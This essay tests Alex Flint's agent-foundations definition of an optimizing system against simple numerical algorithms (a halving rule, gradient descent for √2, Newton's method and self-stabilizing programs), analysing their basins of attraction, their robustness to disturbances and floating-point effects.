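# Self-stabilizing algorithms and iterative numerical methods as optimizing systems

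## What is an optimizing system, and why test the idea on algorithms?

Alex Flint (2020) defined an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization* as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting arrangements into a narrow range of final ones, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The term belongs to agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that tries to work out exactly what agents, goals and optimization are. Flint's examples include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, a tree growing to full height, a team of people building a house, and a computer calculating the square root of two.

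"Optimization" already had two established meanings. In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that finds the input that minimizes or maximizes a function, called the objective function. Engineers use the word for improving a process or an object, such as increasing a nail factory's output relative to its costs. Flint wanted to know what the program and the factory have in common. He treats the optimizer and the thing being optimized, which are usually considered separately, as one system, and looks only at how the whole behaves. An optimizing system must tend to evolve towards a target configuration set from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and must keep tending towards the same target set despite perturbations.

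### The vocabulary on one small rule

Suppose a computer register holds a whole number between 0 and 1023, and a rule halves the number and drops any remainder. Iteration, which means applying the rule repeatedly to its own output, takes 1000 to 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. Half of 0 is 0, so the number then stops changing. A state that the rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point.

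A configuration, or state, assigns a value to everything in the system that can vary. Here only the number in the register varies, so the configuration space (the set of all configurations) has 1024 members. The target set contains only the state 0. The basin of attraction contains every state from which the system ends up in the target set. The Santa Fe Institute, in its glossary entry *basin of attraction*, compares this to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows towards the lowest point. Under the halving rule, a starting number x becomes x/2^k, rounded down, after k steps. Every number the register can hold is smaller than 2^10, so all of them reach 0 within ten steps, and the basin is the whole configuration space.

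A perturbation is a change to the configuration that the system's own rule did not make. Suppose the run from 1000 has got down to 62 when someone overwrites the register with 900. The rule continues from there, through 450, 225 and so on, and still reaches 0, after fourteen steps in total instead of ten.

If the register can also hold negative numbers, with a range of −1024 to 1023, and the machine always rounds down, the rule has two fixed points, 0 and −1. Starting from −5, it gives −3, −2 and then −1, where it stays because half of −1 is −0.5, which rounds down to −1. The basin of 0 is now only the non-negative half of the space, so a fault that turns 62 into −62 moves the system out of it permanently. Flint says that a system pushed out of its basin "dies". But if 0 and −1 both count as targets, the basin is the whole space again and the same fault does no harm. The rule doesn't determine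 which description to use, so the person describing the system has to choose the target set.

Two other rules on the same register fall outside the definition. A rule that leaves every number unchanged keeps the system wherever it is, so the target set is as large as the basin. Flint excludes a capped water bottle, a test case he takes from Daniel Filan, for the same reason. The cap keeps the water in, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back. A rule that adds 1 at each step, wrapping from 1023 to 0, never settles. If someone pushes this counter forward by 50, it stays 50 ahead of where it would have been, much as a satellite nudged into a new orbit stays in that orbit.

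Flint does not say how small the target set must be. He considers the universe, which drifts towards maximum disorder, and notes that almost every possible configuration is already close to that state. The target set would then fill nearly the whole basin, so he concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. He treats optimization as a matter of degree and offers three ways to compare systems.

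### Robustness, duality, retargetability

An optimizing system's robustness is how many dimensions one can disturb it along, and how far along each, before it stops tending toward its target. A self-driving car may recover if someone moves it to another position on the road but fail if someone changes the memory that holds its code.

Duality is the extent to which one can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides neatly, but a tree does not, because no separable part of it does the growing for the rest.

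A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. For example, changing a few of the robot's memory registers can make it move the vase to a different spot, but generally no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place in the valley.

The halving program scores high on duality, because it still works after its number is overwritten but probably fails if an instruction is overwritten. Writing to the register cannot change its target. A slight variant stores a second number, c, and halves the distance between x and c instead of halving x. Writing a new value to c then changes the target. Because the system does not return to its old target after this perturbation, the same write counts against the program's robustness and in favour of its retargetability.

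### Yudkowsky's earlier test

Flint contrasted his definition with an older one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who measures optimization by how improbable the result is. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from the process's preference ordering over possible outcomes and a measure of the outcome space, which can be a simple count if the space is finite. To get the amount of optimization in bits, one counts the outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual outcome, divides by the total, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal.

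The signed register has 2048 states, and in this example numbers nearer to 0 rank higher. If the register ends at 0, one state in 2048 is at least that good, so the score is 11 bits. If it ends at 3, the seven states from −3 to 3 are at least that good, so the score is about 8.2 bits.

Yudkowsky's scale gives a register at 0 the same score whether the halving rule brought it there or somebody typed in the 0. Flint would overwrite the register with 900 and see whether it returns to 0. His definition requires no mind with preferences, only a set of states to which the system keeps returning. But it gives no partial credit, so a register at 3, which earns most of the bits on Yudkowsky's scale, is for Flint not yet in the target set. In a review published beneath Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy preferred a graded scale for describing agents and called the clause about perturbations redundant.

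Yudkowsky and Flint partly agree about perturbation. Yudkowsky remarks that describing a system as an optimizer is more useful than explaining it mechanically when we can disturb it enough to lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict a narrow final outcome. He treats this as a rule for when an observer gains by using the term "optimization", whereas Flint makes reaching a narrow outcome despite disturbance the defining property of an optimizing system.

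Both tests also depend on what counts as a state. If the original halving rule runs in a 64-bit register instead of a 10-bit one, it scores 64 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, even though the program is no more sophisticated. On Flint's test, the basin also becomes much larger relative to the target.

### The variable or the whole computer

Flint insists that the configuration of a program is the arrangement of all the atoms in the computer. His example is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an estimate a small step in whichever direction lowers the objective function. The target set is every arrangement in which the memory cells for the estimate hold the best value, and the basin is every arrangement in which there is a working computer running the code. He rejects the natural alternative of treating the estimate alone as the configuration, because the estimate is an inert object that something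 outside it improves, and the definition was meant to cover the whole system.

One drawback is that "a working computer" has no exact definition, so the basin has no exact boundary. Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025) raises a separate difficulty from physics. It describes convergence on an attractor as the typical picture of optimization, but points out that a closed system as a whole cannot converge this way. The halving rule sends both 14 and 15 to 7, so the starting number can't be recovered from the 7. By contrast, under the microscopic laws of physics, different starting states always lead to different final states. If every state in a basin ends in the target set, the target set must then be at least as large as the basin, but Flint requires it to be smaller. Convergence can therefore happen only in part of the system, while the differences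 between starting states pass into another part, for instance as waste heat.

Flint describes his optimizing systems as physically closed, so the objection applies to his wording. He concedes a related point, that any sealed system eventually runs down, and suggests either assuming an external power source or considering behaviour only up to some time T. Assuming a power source helps here if waste heat can also leave, because the system is then no longer closed. Limiting the time does not help, because the counting argument holds at every moment.

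To get exact results about an algorithm, one has to treat a few variables as the configuration and hold the code and hardware fixed, which is roughly what Flint warns against. Daniel C argues that a convergent system has to be part of something larger anyway, which makes this choice easier to defend. But a theorem about the estimate covers only damage to the estimate, not to the code or the chip.

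### Why algorithms make good tests

"There is not a currently accepted formal definition of an optimizing system", according to *Defining optimization*, a page on the undated wiki of Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. In *About this wiki*, Altair describes the wiki as a continual work in progress that he initially wrote alone. Dovetail's *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. This definition combines Yudkowsky's ordering with Flint's movement through time. Robustness, which Flint includes in his definition, is here a separate measure that applies only when one can locate an optimizer in some region of the system. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* lists finding definitions that people will generally agree on among the problems still to solve.

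Examples like the house do little to settle such disagreements. Flint's basin for the house is "all the possible arrangements of viable humans and building materials". Nobody can list those arrangements or tell whether a doubtful one, such as one where two builders are ill and half the timber is wet, is in the basin.

For an algorithm, we can write down the state space, the rule and the target exactly, so each clause of the definition becomes a claim we can prove or refute. Every number from 0 to 1023 reaches 0 within ten steps of halving, as the one-line proof above shows. Repeated halving doesn't take every whole number to 0, though, because −1 never gets there. The target set has one member and the basin has 1024. The ten-bit register returns to 0 within ten steps of the last overwrite, however many times someone has overwritten it.

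Passing such a test would not show that the definition fits trees or builders. Dovetail calls simple systems with attractors "boring" optimization. The group accepts that they count but thinks the interesting cases are agents. The boring cases are useful mainly for exposing flaws in the definition, since a clause that is empty or ambiguous for a ten-bit register is unlikely to be clearer for a building site.

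Three families of algorithms are suitable test cases. Root-finders, such as Newton's method, search for a number where a given function equals zero. They start with a guess and repeatedly replace it with one that is usually better. Error-correcting memories store data redundantly, so that a repair rule can restore bits that a fault has flipped. Self-stabilizing programs typically run on several machines, none of which has access to the overall state, and they reach correct joint behaviour whatever state the machines start in.

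The last family goes back to Edsger Dijkstra's 1974 paper *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*. Dijkstra assumed a criterion that marks some states of the whole system as "legitimate". He called the system self-stabilizing if, whatever state it starts in and whichever machine moves next, it is guaranteed to reach a legitimate state in a finite number of moves. Legitimate states correspond to Flint's target configurations. Dijkstra dismissed the case in which all states are legitimate as trivial, and Flint finds the same fault with the bottle cap.

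Flint does not mention self-stabilization. His worked algorithm is a square-root program, followed by a more general discussion of gradient descent, and he connects his definition to the theory of attractors in dynamical systems. Dijkstra was writing forty-six years earlier about machines that have to take turns. The comparison between them is an interpretation that neither man made, and their accounts differ on one point. Flint holds that every basin has an outer boundary. A self-stabilizing program's basin is by definition its entire state space, so the program can leave it only if something outside the state space changes, such as the program itself.

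## What happens when a running square-root program is disturbed?

Flint's first worked example in *The ground of optimization* is a short Python program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with the estimate x = 1 and adjusts it to minimize the objective (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2 and positive otherwise. On each pass through its loop, the program computes the slope of the objective at x, called the gradient, which is 4x(x² − 2). If the gradient is smaller in size than 10⁻⁸, the loop ends and x is the answer. Otherwise the program multiplies the gradient by the step size, 0.001, subtracts the result from x, and repeats.

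Flint imagines someone pausing the program with a debugger, a tool for inspecting and editing running code, and overwriting x. The next pass computes the slope at the new value and starts moving x back towards √2. Flint then makes three claims that need correcting. He says that the basin of attraction contains every floating-point number x could hold (floating-point numbers are the finite set of values, with about 16 significant digits in Python, that computers use for non-integers). He also says that the target set contains only √2, and that a disturbed run, given time to converge, will produce an answer "bit-for-bit identical" to that of an undisturbed one.

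### Which estimates lead back to a root

Substituting the gradient into the update gives a single rule for each pass:

x → x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

This leaves three values unchanged: √2, −√2 and 0. If x² is between 2 and 502, the multiplier in brackets is between −1 and 1, so x moves closer to zero, sometimes changing sign. If x is nonzero and x² is below 2, the multiplier is slightly more than 1, so x moves slowly away from zero. In both cases the size of x tends towards √2. If x² is 502, the multiplier is exactly −1, and x alternates between about 22.4 and −22.4 forever. If x² is above 502, every pass moves x further from zero.

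| Starting estimate | Next two values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008 | √2 |
| 10 | 6.08, 5.23 | √2 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42, 13.46 | √2 |
| 25 | −37.3, 170.0 | overflow error |
| 0 | none | stops at once with answer 0 |

From 25, six updates take the estimate to about 4 × 10⁸⁴. On the seventh pass, Python halts with an overflow error because the objective, roughly the fourth power of the estimate, exceeds the largest number it can store. The program computes the objective but never uses it.

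The outer edge of the basin is therefore √502 for this step size. In general, for a step size s, x² must be less than 2 + 1/(2s), so no fixed step size works from every starting point. Reducing s to 10⁻⁶ moves the edge out to about 707, but the program then needs about a thousand times as many passes.

*On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias* (Xia, Massei and colleagues, 2022) restates the usual guarantee for gradient descent in exact arithmetic. The guarantee requires a convex objective (one shaped like a single bowl), a limit L on how quickly the slope can change, and a step size of at most 1/L. Flint assumes a convex objective in his later, general discussion of gradient descent, but the objective in his square-root program is not convex, because it has two dips with a hump between them at 0. It also has no limit L, because its slope changes faster and faster as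 x grows.

The same edge follows from a more general result in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025), which studies gradient descent on two numbers u and v whose product should equal a target y. If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and with y = 2 and a step size of 0.004 each follows exactly the rule above. The paper's formula for the starting points that converge then reduces to x² < 502. However, the theorem covers almost all starting pairs, not every pair, and those with u = v are a small enough set that they could all be exceptions. Settling Flint's case therefore still requires the direct argument about the multiplier.

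Liang and Montúfar also proved that close to the edge, an arbitrarily small change in the starting point can change which solution the method finds. Flint's program behaves similarly. Positive starting values up to √252 (about 15.87) lead to √2, values from there to about 21.00 lead to −√2, and values from 21.00 to 22.12 lead to √2 again. The bands keep alternating up to the edge, each about a fifth as wide as the one before.

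Whether a change of sign in the estimate matters depends on which roots count as targets. Flint counts only √2, so overwriting the estimate with −5 moves the system permanently out of its basin, and it settles at −√2. If both roots count, the program still reaches a target from −5, but its answer can differ from one disturbance to another. The objective is zero at both roots, so it doesn't favour either.

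### How much of the number line is in the basin?

Near 0 the gradient is about −8x, so any estimate smaller in size than 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, not just 0 itself, passes the stopping test, and the program wrongly returns it as the answer. An estimate far from 0 can lead to the same error. The update rule sends √252 exactly to 0, and starting from 15.8745078664, which agrees with √252 to twelve significant digits, the program makes one update and stops with an answer of about −2.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

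The program therefore recovers from estimates between 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ and 22.4 in size, apart from some very narrow gaps like this one. That covers most numbers a person would think of typing, but only about one in sixty of the numbers the variable can hold. Xia and colleagues list the range of the 64-bit format, which Python uses for floating-point numbers, as about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, with some still smaller numbers held at reduced precision. Each doubling within that range contains the same number of representable values, so there are as many between 1 and 2 as between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. The full range contains more than 2,000 doublings, and the basin covers 34 of them. Slightly more than half of the numbers outside the basin are too large, and the rest are so small that the program stops at once.

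A random number is a severe test, though. Hardware faults more often flip a single bit, and the program copes much better with those. Suppose the estimate has nearly reached √2 and one of its 64 bits flips:

- The 52 bits for the digits after the leading one can only move it within the range from 1 to 2, and the program recovers.
- The sign bit sends it to −√2.
- Ten of the eleven exponent bits shrink it. Five of those leave it large enough to recover, while the other five make it so small that the program stops with an answer near zero.
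- The last exponent bit turns it into the special value "not a number". Every comparison with that value comes out false, so the stopping test never succeeds and the loop runs forever.

So the program still reaches √2 after 57 of the 64 flips. The estimate counts as one dimension in Flint's measure of robustness, but the program recovers from either under 2% or almost 90% of disturbances to the estimate, depending on which disturbances are considered likely.

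### The other variables

Flint contrasts his square-root program with ordinary code, such as a web server, in which overwriting a variable usually has no effect, crashes the program or produces a wrong answer. He says his program is robust only to changes in its estimate. Its other variables behave more like a web server's, although not all in the same way.

Overwriting the stored objective changes nothing, because no other line reads it.

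The program recomputes the gradient on every pass, so a corrupted gradient lasts at most one pass, but it can still do lasting damage. If someone sets it to 0 just before the stopping test, the loop ends and the current x becomes the answer, which would be about 1.04 ten passes after starting from 1. If the fault comes between the test and the update, the program subtracts the wrong amount from x, which is equivalent to disturbing x itself. When x is close to √2, a false gradient of 100 moves it to about 1.31 and the program recovers, but a false gradient of 25,000 moves it to about −23.6, outside the basin.

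The program sets the step size only once, before the loop, so any corruption of it is permanent. If the step size becomes 0, x stops moving and the loop runs forever, unless x is already close enough to a root to pass the test. Close to either root, each pass multiplies the error by 1 − 16s, where s is the step size. If s is above 0.125, the error grows and neither root attracts the estimate. Flipping a single bit can change the stored step size from 0.001 to 0.256, which is over that limit.

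If a flipped sign bit makes the step size −0.001, the program climbs the objective instead of descending it. Any estimate between −√2 and √2 moves toward the local maximum at 0, where the program stops and returns a number close to 0. Estimates outside that range grow in magnitude until the program crashes. In Flint's terms, this fault retargets the system. He gives a similar example of a robot moving a ball to the bottom of a valley. Flipping the sign of some critical computations makes the robot take the ball to the highest point instead.

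Once the loop has ended, the program never changes x again, so if someone overwrites the answer, the wrong value stays. The same happens if someone overwrites x during the final pass, after the program has computed a tiny gradient but before it tests that gradient, because the loop then ends with the new value in place. The program can repair its estimate only if it computes the gradient again after the disturbance. A self-stabilizing program must be able to recover from a disturbance at any time, so it can never terminate.

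### Identical to the last bit?

Close to √2 the gradient is about 16 times the error in x, so the stopping test ends the run once the error is below 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each pass removes only 1.6% of the error, so the final error is always just under that limit. An undisturbed run from 1 approaches the root from below and stops after roughly 1,300 passes, near 1.41421356175. If someone overwrites the estimate with 10 during the run, the program approaches from above and stops near 1.41421356299, which differs in the ninth decimal place. Even two runs that approach from the same side will usually end on different numbers, because the range in which they can stop contains about 45,000 floating-point numbers.

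Flint's claim, however, was about a run that converges "to within machine precision", and the stopping test prevents that. Without the test, the estimate keeps changing until rounding stops it. The computer rounds each new value of x to a floating-point number, and between 1 and 2 these numbers are about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. Xia and colleagues explain that gradient descent stalls when the update is less than half the gap to the next number, because the result rounds back to the old value. In their example, which minimizes (x − 1024)² in an 8-bit format, the estimate stays fixed from the eighth step onwards, short of 1024, although the format can represent 1024 exactly.

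In Flint's program, each update is 0.016 times the error, so the estimate stops changing when the error is about 31 times the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers. Just before that, each update moves the estimate by exactly one gap, so it passes through every floating-point number until it reaches the first one where the update rounds to zero. Any two runs that approach from the same side therefore end on exactly the same number, and Flint's claim holds for them. Overwriting the estimate with 0.5 leaves the final answer unchanged, but overwriting it with 10 shifts the answer by about 62 floating-point numbers, from roughly 1.414213562373088 to 1.414213562373102.

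A small disturbance is a bigger problem for the claim than a large one. If someone moves a stalled estimate ten floating-point numbers closer to the root, it stays there, because the update is too small to move it from the new position either. The program leaves every estimate within this strip of about 60 numbers unchanged.

In a comment on the essay, a reader asked whether Flint's statement that the answer would be exactly the same was true of the last digit. Flint replied that setting the last digit to 0 afterwards would make the result repeatable, but he conceded that most numerical algorithms are "not quite as perfectly stable as I claimed". Setting the last digit to 0 would not be enough here. With the stopping test, the answers agree only after rounding to eight decimal places, which discards about half the digits. Without it, they already differ in the thirteenth decimal place. Rounding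 also can't guarantee agreement in general, because for some other square root the two answers could fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

The exchange also affects the target set. For gradient descent in general, Flint accepts the floating-point number closest to the best value as the target. His program doesn't reach that number from starting values such as 1 or 10, with or without the stopping test, so on this strict reading it never reaches its target set. The original program does reach a wider target set, made up of every floating-point number within 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ of √2. This set has about 5.6 million members, but it is still a tiny fraction of the basin and fits what the program was meant to do.

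Rounding at random would remove the stall. Xia and colleagues analyse a scheme that rounds up or down with probabilities chosen so that small updates are preserved on average. The estimate could then keep moving towards the root, but random rounding in effect disturbs it slightly at every step, so even two runs with no other disturbance could end on different numbers.

### What Python's own square root does

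Flint introduces the program as roughly what happens inside Python's math.sqrt, and he shows that function's output for 2 as 1.41421356237. The program as written can't have produced that value, because its answers are wrong from the ninth or tenth decimal place onwards. A comment in the source code of CPython, the standard version of Python, describes the math module as "standard C math library functions", so the method math.sqrt uses depends on the computer's C library.

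Those libraries compute square roots without gradient descent. In the GNU C Library's *e_sqrt.c*, the code for one family of processors uses the compiler's built-in square root where one exists, which is normally a single processor instruction. In musl, another C library, an older version of *e sqrt* generates the 53 binary digits of the result and then one more to decide how to round it. Moshier's *sqrt.c.src* (2000), part of a separate mathematical library, starts from an approximate formula and then applies Heron's iteration three times. Heron's iteration, which is Newton's method for this problem, replaces x with the average of x and 2/x.

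These methods are much more accurate than Flint's loop. The standard model of floating-point arithmetic that Xia and colleagues use treats a square root as one operation with a relative error of at most 2⁻⁵³. The error in the stalled version of Flint's program is more than forty times that bound. But these methods are less able to recover from a fault partway through. A routine that computes the root digit by digit doesn't go back to change an earlier digit. Heron's iteration would correct a bad estimate if it had enough rounds left, but Moshier's routine always does exactly three. Ignoring its initial scaling, if the estimate were overwritten with 10 just before the last round, the routine would return 5.1.

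## From which starting points does Newton's method reach a root?

Newton's method solves an equation f(x) = 0 by repeatedly replacing a curve with a straight line. At the current estimate x, the tangent to the graph of f has height f(x) and slope f′(x), so it crosses zero at a distance f(x)/f′(x) from x. The crossing point becomes the next estimate:

x → x − f(x)/f′(x)

For x² − 2 the slope is 2x, so Newton's rule simplifies to replacing x with the average of x and 2/x, which is Heron's iteration. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.41667 and 1.4142157, and the fourth step is within 2 × 10⁻¹² of √2. From the same start, Flint's gradient-descent program needs about 1,300 passes to get nine digits right.

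The speed comes from the way the error changes. If the current estimate is x and its error is e = x − √2, then a line of algebra gives

next error = e²/(2x)

Near the root, squaring a small error roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step. The formula also never gives a negative error when x is positive, so from any positive start, every estimate after the first is at least √2. Above √2, 2/x is smaller than x, so averaging the two lowers the estimate. The estimates therefore fall towards √2 without passing it, and they can't converge to anything higher because √2 is the only positive fixed point. By symmetry, negative starts converge to −√2. The method fails at 0, where the tangent is horizontal and the rule divides by zero.

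### The exact basins for √2

Arthur Cayley found a neater description in *Application of the Newton-Fourier Method to an Imaginary Root of an Equation* (1879), and it also covers complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1 and correspond to the points of a plane. Cayley treated any equation x² = n². With n = √2, his idea is to describe an estimate by

w = (x − √2)/(x + √2)

The size of w is the distance from x to √2 divided by the distance from x to −√2. After one Newton step, the difference from √2 is (x − √2)²/(2x) and the difference from −√2 is (x + √2)²/(2x). Dividing the first by the second gives w², so each step squares w.

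After k steps, the starting value of w has been raised to the power 2ᵏ. If |w| < 1 at the start, w shrinks to 0 and x tends to √2. If |w| > 1, w grows without limit and x tends to −√2. The method therefore converges to whichever root is nearer the starting point. The boundary between the two basins is the imaginary axis, where every point is equally far from both roots.

On that axis the size of w stays exactly 1. The estimate √2·i moves to 0, where the rule is undefined, while 0.8165i moves to −0.8165i and back forever. A tiny push to either side of the axis sends the estimate to a root, because the size of w then moves away from 1. For example, a size of 1.001 becomes about 1.002 after one step and 1.004 after two.

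Changing the equation to x² + 2 = 0 rotates the basins and their boundary by 90 degrees. The roots are now ±√2·i and the boundary is the real line, so Newton's method fails from every real starting point. A program that stores only real numbers therefore has no basin for this equation. If the configuration space is extended to the complex numbers, the same update rule reaches a root from nearly the whole plane.

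An estimate inside the basin may at first move away from its root. For √2, the first step takes an estimate of 0.1 to 10.05. Cayley proved that every step brings the estimate closer if it starts within a distance of two-thirds of |n| from the root, a region he called the "safe circle". For √2, this distance is about 0.94. An estimate that starts outside the circle may move away from the root for several steps, but w still shrinks at each step.

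Newton's method also copes better than gradient descent with the single-bit faults considered earlier. If a bit of a nearly correct estimate flips and the loop keeps running, the method returns to √2 after 62 of the 64 possible flips, against 57 for Flint's program. Flipping the sign bit or the bit that produces "not a number" still prevents recovery. Recovery can also be slow. One flip makes the estimate about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, the next step makes it enormous, and the method then has to halve it about 500 times to return to √2.

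### Cayley's problem

The same argument works for every quadratic with two different roots, because w can be defined from any two different roots. Cayley then asked how to divide the plane for other equations so that all starting points in one region lead to the same root. In *On the Newton-Fourier Imaginary Problem* (1880), he wrote of this division for the cubic that "the author had not succeeded in finding it".

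The equation z³ − 1 = 0 is a simple case that defeats any division by ordinary curves. Its roots are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.866i, spaced evenly around a circle, and Newton's rule is

z → (2/3)z + 1/(3z²)

Far from 0 the second term is negligible, so each step keeps the estimate's direction and moves it a third of the way towards 0. Close to 0 the second term dominates and sends the estimate far away. Because of the z², the direction in which it lands depends on twice its starting angle. The start 0.01 lands near 3,333 and then moves in to the root 1. The start 0.005 − 0.00866i lands equally far out, in the direction of the root −0.5 + 0.866i, and moves in to that root. Its mirror image, 0.005 + 0.00866i, reaches the third root. Shrinking all three starts, even by a factor of a million, doesn't change which roots they reach, so every disc around 0, however small, contains starts for every root.

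The same mixture occurs elsewhere. One step of Newton's method moves the point −0.794 to 0 and maps a small disc around it onto a small region around 0, so the disc also contains starting points that lead to each of the three roots. Other points lead to −0.794, and still others lead to those, so the mixture occurs at infinitely many places and at every scale. Each point on the edge of one basin is also on the edge of the other two, whereas an ordinary curve has only two sides. The boundary is a fractal, meaning that magnifying it reveals more detail of the same kind.

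As with the two roots in Flint's program, crossing the boundary matters only if the target is a single root. Newton's method reaches one of the three roots from almost every starting point in the plane, but if the target is the root 1, a disturbance of 0.01 at the starting point 0.01 can keep the method from reaching it.

Even when the target is a single root, the method doesn't stay vulnerable to disturbances for the whole run. For this cubic, one step turns an error e, now measured as the distance from 1, into e²(2z + 1)/(3z²), so the error shrinks from anywhere within 0.34 of that root. Once the estimate has nearly reached the root, only a disturbance larger than 0.34 can send the method elsewhere. Flint's definition treats robustness as a property of the system, but here it grows during a single run.

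### A trap that contains no root

For z³ − 2z + 2, an error in the starting point can cost more than a change of root. Newton's rule for it is

z → (2z³ − 2)/(3z² − 2)

Newton's method takes 0 to 1 and 1 back to 0, so it alternates between them, although neither is a root: the polynomial is 2 at 0 and 1 at 1. Nearby starts converge to this cycle. If an estimate is a small distance ε from 0, the next is about 1 + 1.5ε², and the one after is about 9ε². Starting from 0.1, every second estimate is 0.1, 0.080, 0.052, 0.023, 0.005, and soon 0 to machine precision. Starting from 0.2, the estimates move away from the cycle, wander for about fifteen steps, and then converge to the real root at −1.769.

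*How to Find All Roots of Complex Polynomials by Newton's Method*, by Hubbard, Schleicher and Sutherland, uses this cubic as an example in which an open set of starting points never leads to a root. "Open" means that a small enough change to a trapped starting point leaves it trapped. Small changes to the coefficients don't remove the trap either. Under Flint's definition, the pair {0, 1} is a valid target set, because it has a basin around it and the system returns to it after small disturbances. Newton's method is therefore an optimizing system here, but its target is not one that a user of a root-finder wants.

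A theorem of the French mathematician Pierre Fatou makes such traps detectable. Every attracting cycle draws in at least one critical point, a point where the rule's derivative is zero. For Newton's method, the critical points are the roots and the points where f″ is zero. A cubic has only one point of the second kind, the average of its three roots, so a single run from there shows whether the cubic has a trap. If the run reaches a root, there is none. For z³ − 2z + 2 the average is 0, which is on the cycle. For z³ − 1 the average is also 0, but the rule sends 0 to infinity. Infinity repels nearby estimates, so this cubic has no trap, although its boundaries are complicated.

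### Can one test a single starting point?

Most users of Newton's method have one starting point and want to know whether the method will reach a root from it. Two theorems let them check this using quantities they can calculate at the start, without mapping the basins of attraction.

Leonid Kantorovich's theorem, from 1948, uses the size of the slope at the start, the length η of the first Newton step, and a number K that limits how fast the slope can change in the surrounding region. The test quantity is

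h = Kη/|f′(x)|

Let K be a limit on how fast the slope of f changes, and let h be K times the length of the first Newton step, divided by the absolute value of the slope at the starting point. If h is at most 1/2, and the limit K holds over a large enough region around the starting point, then a root exists nearby and Newton's method converges to it. For f(x) = x² − 2, K is 2. At x = 1 the slope is 2 and the first step has length 1/2, so h is exactly 1/2.

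The function (x − 2)² shows why the theorem limits h to 1/2. At x = 1 its value is 1, its slope has size 2 and its K is 2, so it has the same h as x² − 2 and even the same first step, to 1.5. But it has a double root at 2, so each step only halves the distance to the root, and the next steps reach 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. Adding 0.01 to this function raises h to 0.505 and leaves no real root. When h is exactly 1/2, the theorem guarantees convergence but not the usual doubling of correct digits at each step. The digits do double for x² − 2 starting from 1, which is better than the theorem guarantees.

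Kantorovich's K has to hold over a whole region, which can be hard to establish. Stephen Smale's alpha test, from the 1980s, uses derivatives at the starting point only, and it applies to polynomials and other functions that equal their own power series. It multiplies the length of the first step by a second number γ, the largest value over k = 2, 3, 4 and so on of

|f⁽ᵏ⁾(x)/(k!·f′(x))|^(1/(k−1))

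where f⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative. If the product, α, is below (13 − 3√17)/4, or about 0.158, the start is an "approximate zero". That means Newton's method converges from it at full speed straight away, with the error after n steps at most the original error divided by 2 to the power 2ⁿ − 1. For x² − 2, α comes to |x² − 2|/(4x²), exactly half of h.

| Start for x² − 2 | Kantorovich's h (limit 0.5) | Smale's α (limit about 0.158) |
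|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.389 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.245 |

All five starts reach √2. Starts from 1 upwards pass Kantorovich's test and those between 0 and 1 fail it, while only starts between about 1.11 and 2.33 pass Smale's. A start that passes either test is guaranteed to reach the root, but one that fails may still reach it, because each test covers only a region inside the basin. For this equation, the basin is much larger than either region.

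The tests can be combined with another method that first brings the estimate into the region where Newton's method is sure to converge. *Geometry of Polynomials and Root-Finding via Path-Lifting* analyses an algorithm that searches for an approximate zero and then switches to Newton's method. The algorithm works from all but finitely many points on a suitable starting circle.

### Is there a better rule?

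Smale asked whether, for each degree, there is a purely iterative algorithm that avoids the traps of Newton's method. A purely iterative algorithm keeps a single complex number and updates it at every step by the same formula, which combines it with the polynomial's coefficients using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Such an algorithm is generally convergent if it reaches a root for almost every polynomial of the given degree and from almost every start. Newton's method is generally convergent only for degree 2 (*Computing Spectra*, 2015).

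*Families of Rational Maps and Iterative Root-Finding Algorithms* (McMullen, 1987) gives an algorithm that succeeds for cubics and proves that no such algorithm exists for polynomials of degree 4 or more.

His algorithm for z³ + az + b applies Newton's method to a different function with the same roots, the cubic divided by 3az² + 9bz − a². For z³ − 2z + 2, a start at 0, which was caught in a cycle before, now gives −0.286, −0.937, −1.691 and −1.7693, converging to the real root. The new rule has six critical points, counting repeats, and all of them are at the three roots. By Fatou's theorem, any attracting cycle must attract a critical point, so the new rule has no attracting cycles away from the roots.

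The proof for higher degrees depends on a change of coordinates called a Möbius transformation, z → (pz + q)/(rz + s). Suppose a generally convergent algorithm existed for quartics. According to *Some connections of complex dynamics* (2020), its rules for different quartics would form a stable family, meaning roughly that their long-run behaviour doesn't change abruptly as the coefficients vary. By McMullen's rigidity theorem, the rules in a stable family are all the same rule in different Möbius coordinates, apart from an exceptional type that has no attracting points and so can't find roots. The coordinate change would have to carry the four roots of one quartic to the four roots of another. A Möbius transformation can carry any three points to any other three, but for four points it preserves a number called the cross-ratio. The cross-ratio of the roots can differ from one quartic to another,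 so no such algorithm exists. This obstacle doesn't arise for cubics, which have only three roots.

The theorem depends on the limits it places on the algorithm. *On the existence of generally convergent algorithms* (1986) proves that convergent purely iterative algorithms exist if they may also use complex conjugation, which swaps a + bi for a − bi. *Computing Spectra* describes "towers", which run several generally convergent iterations in series and feed the output of one into the next. Towers can solve quartics and quintics but not polynomials of higher degree.

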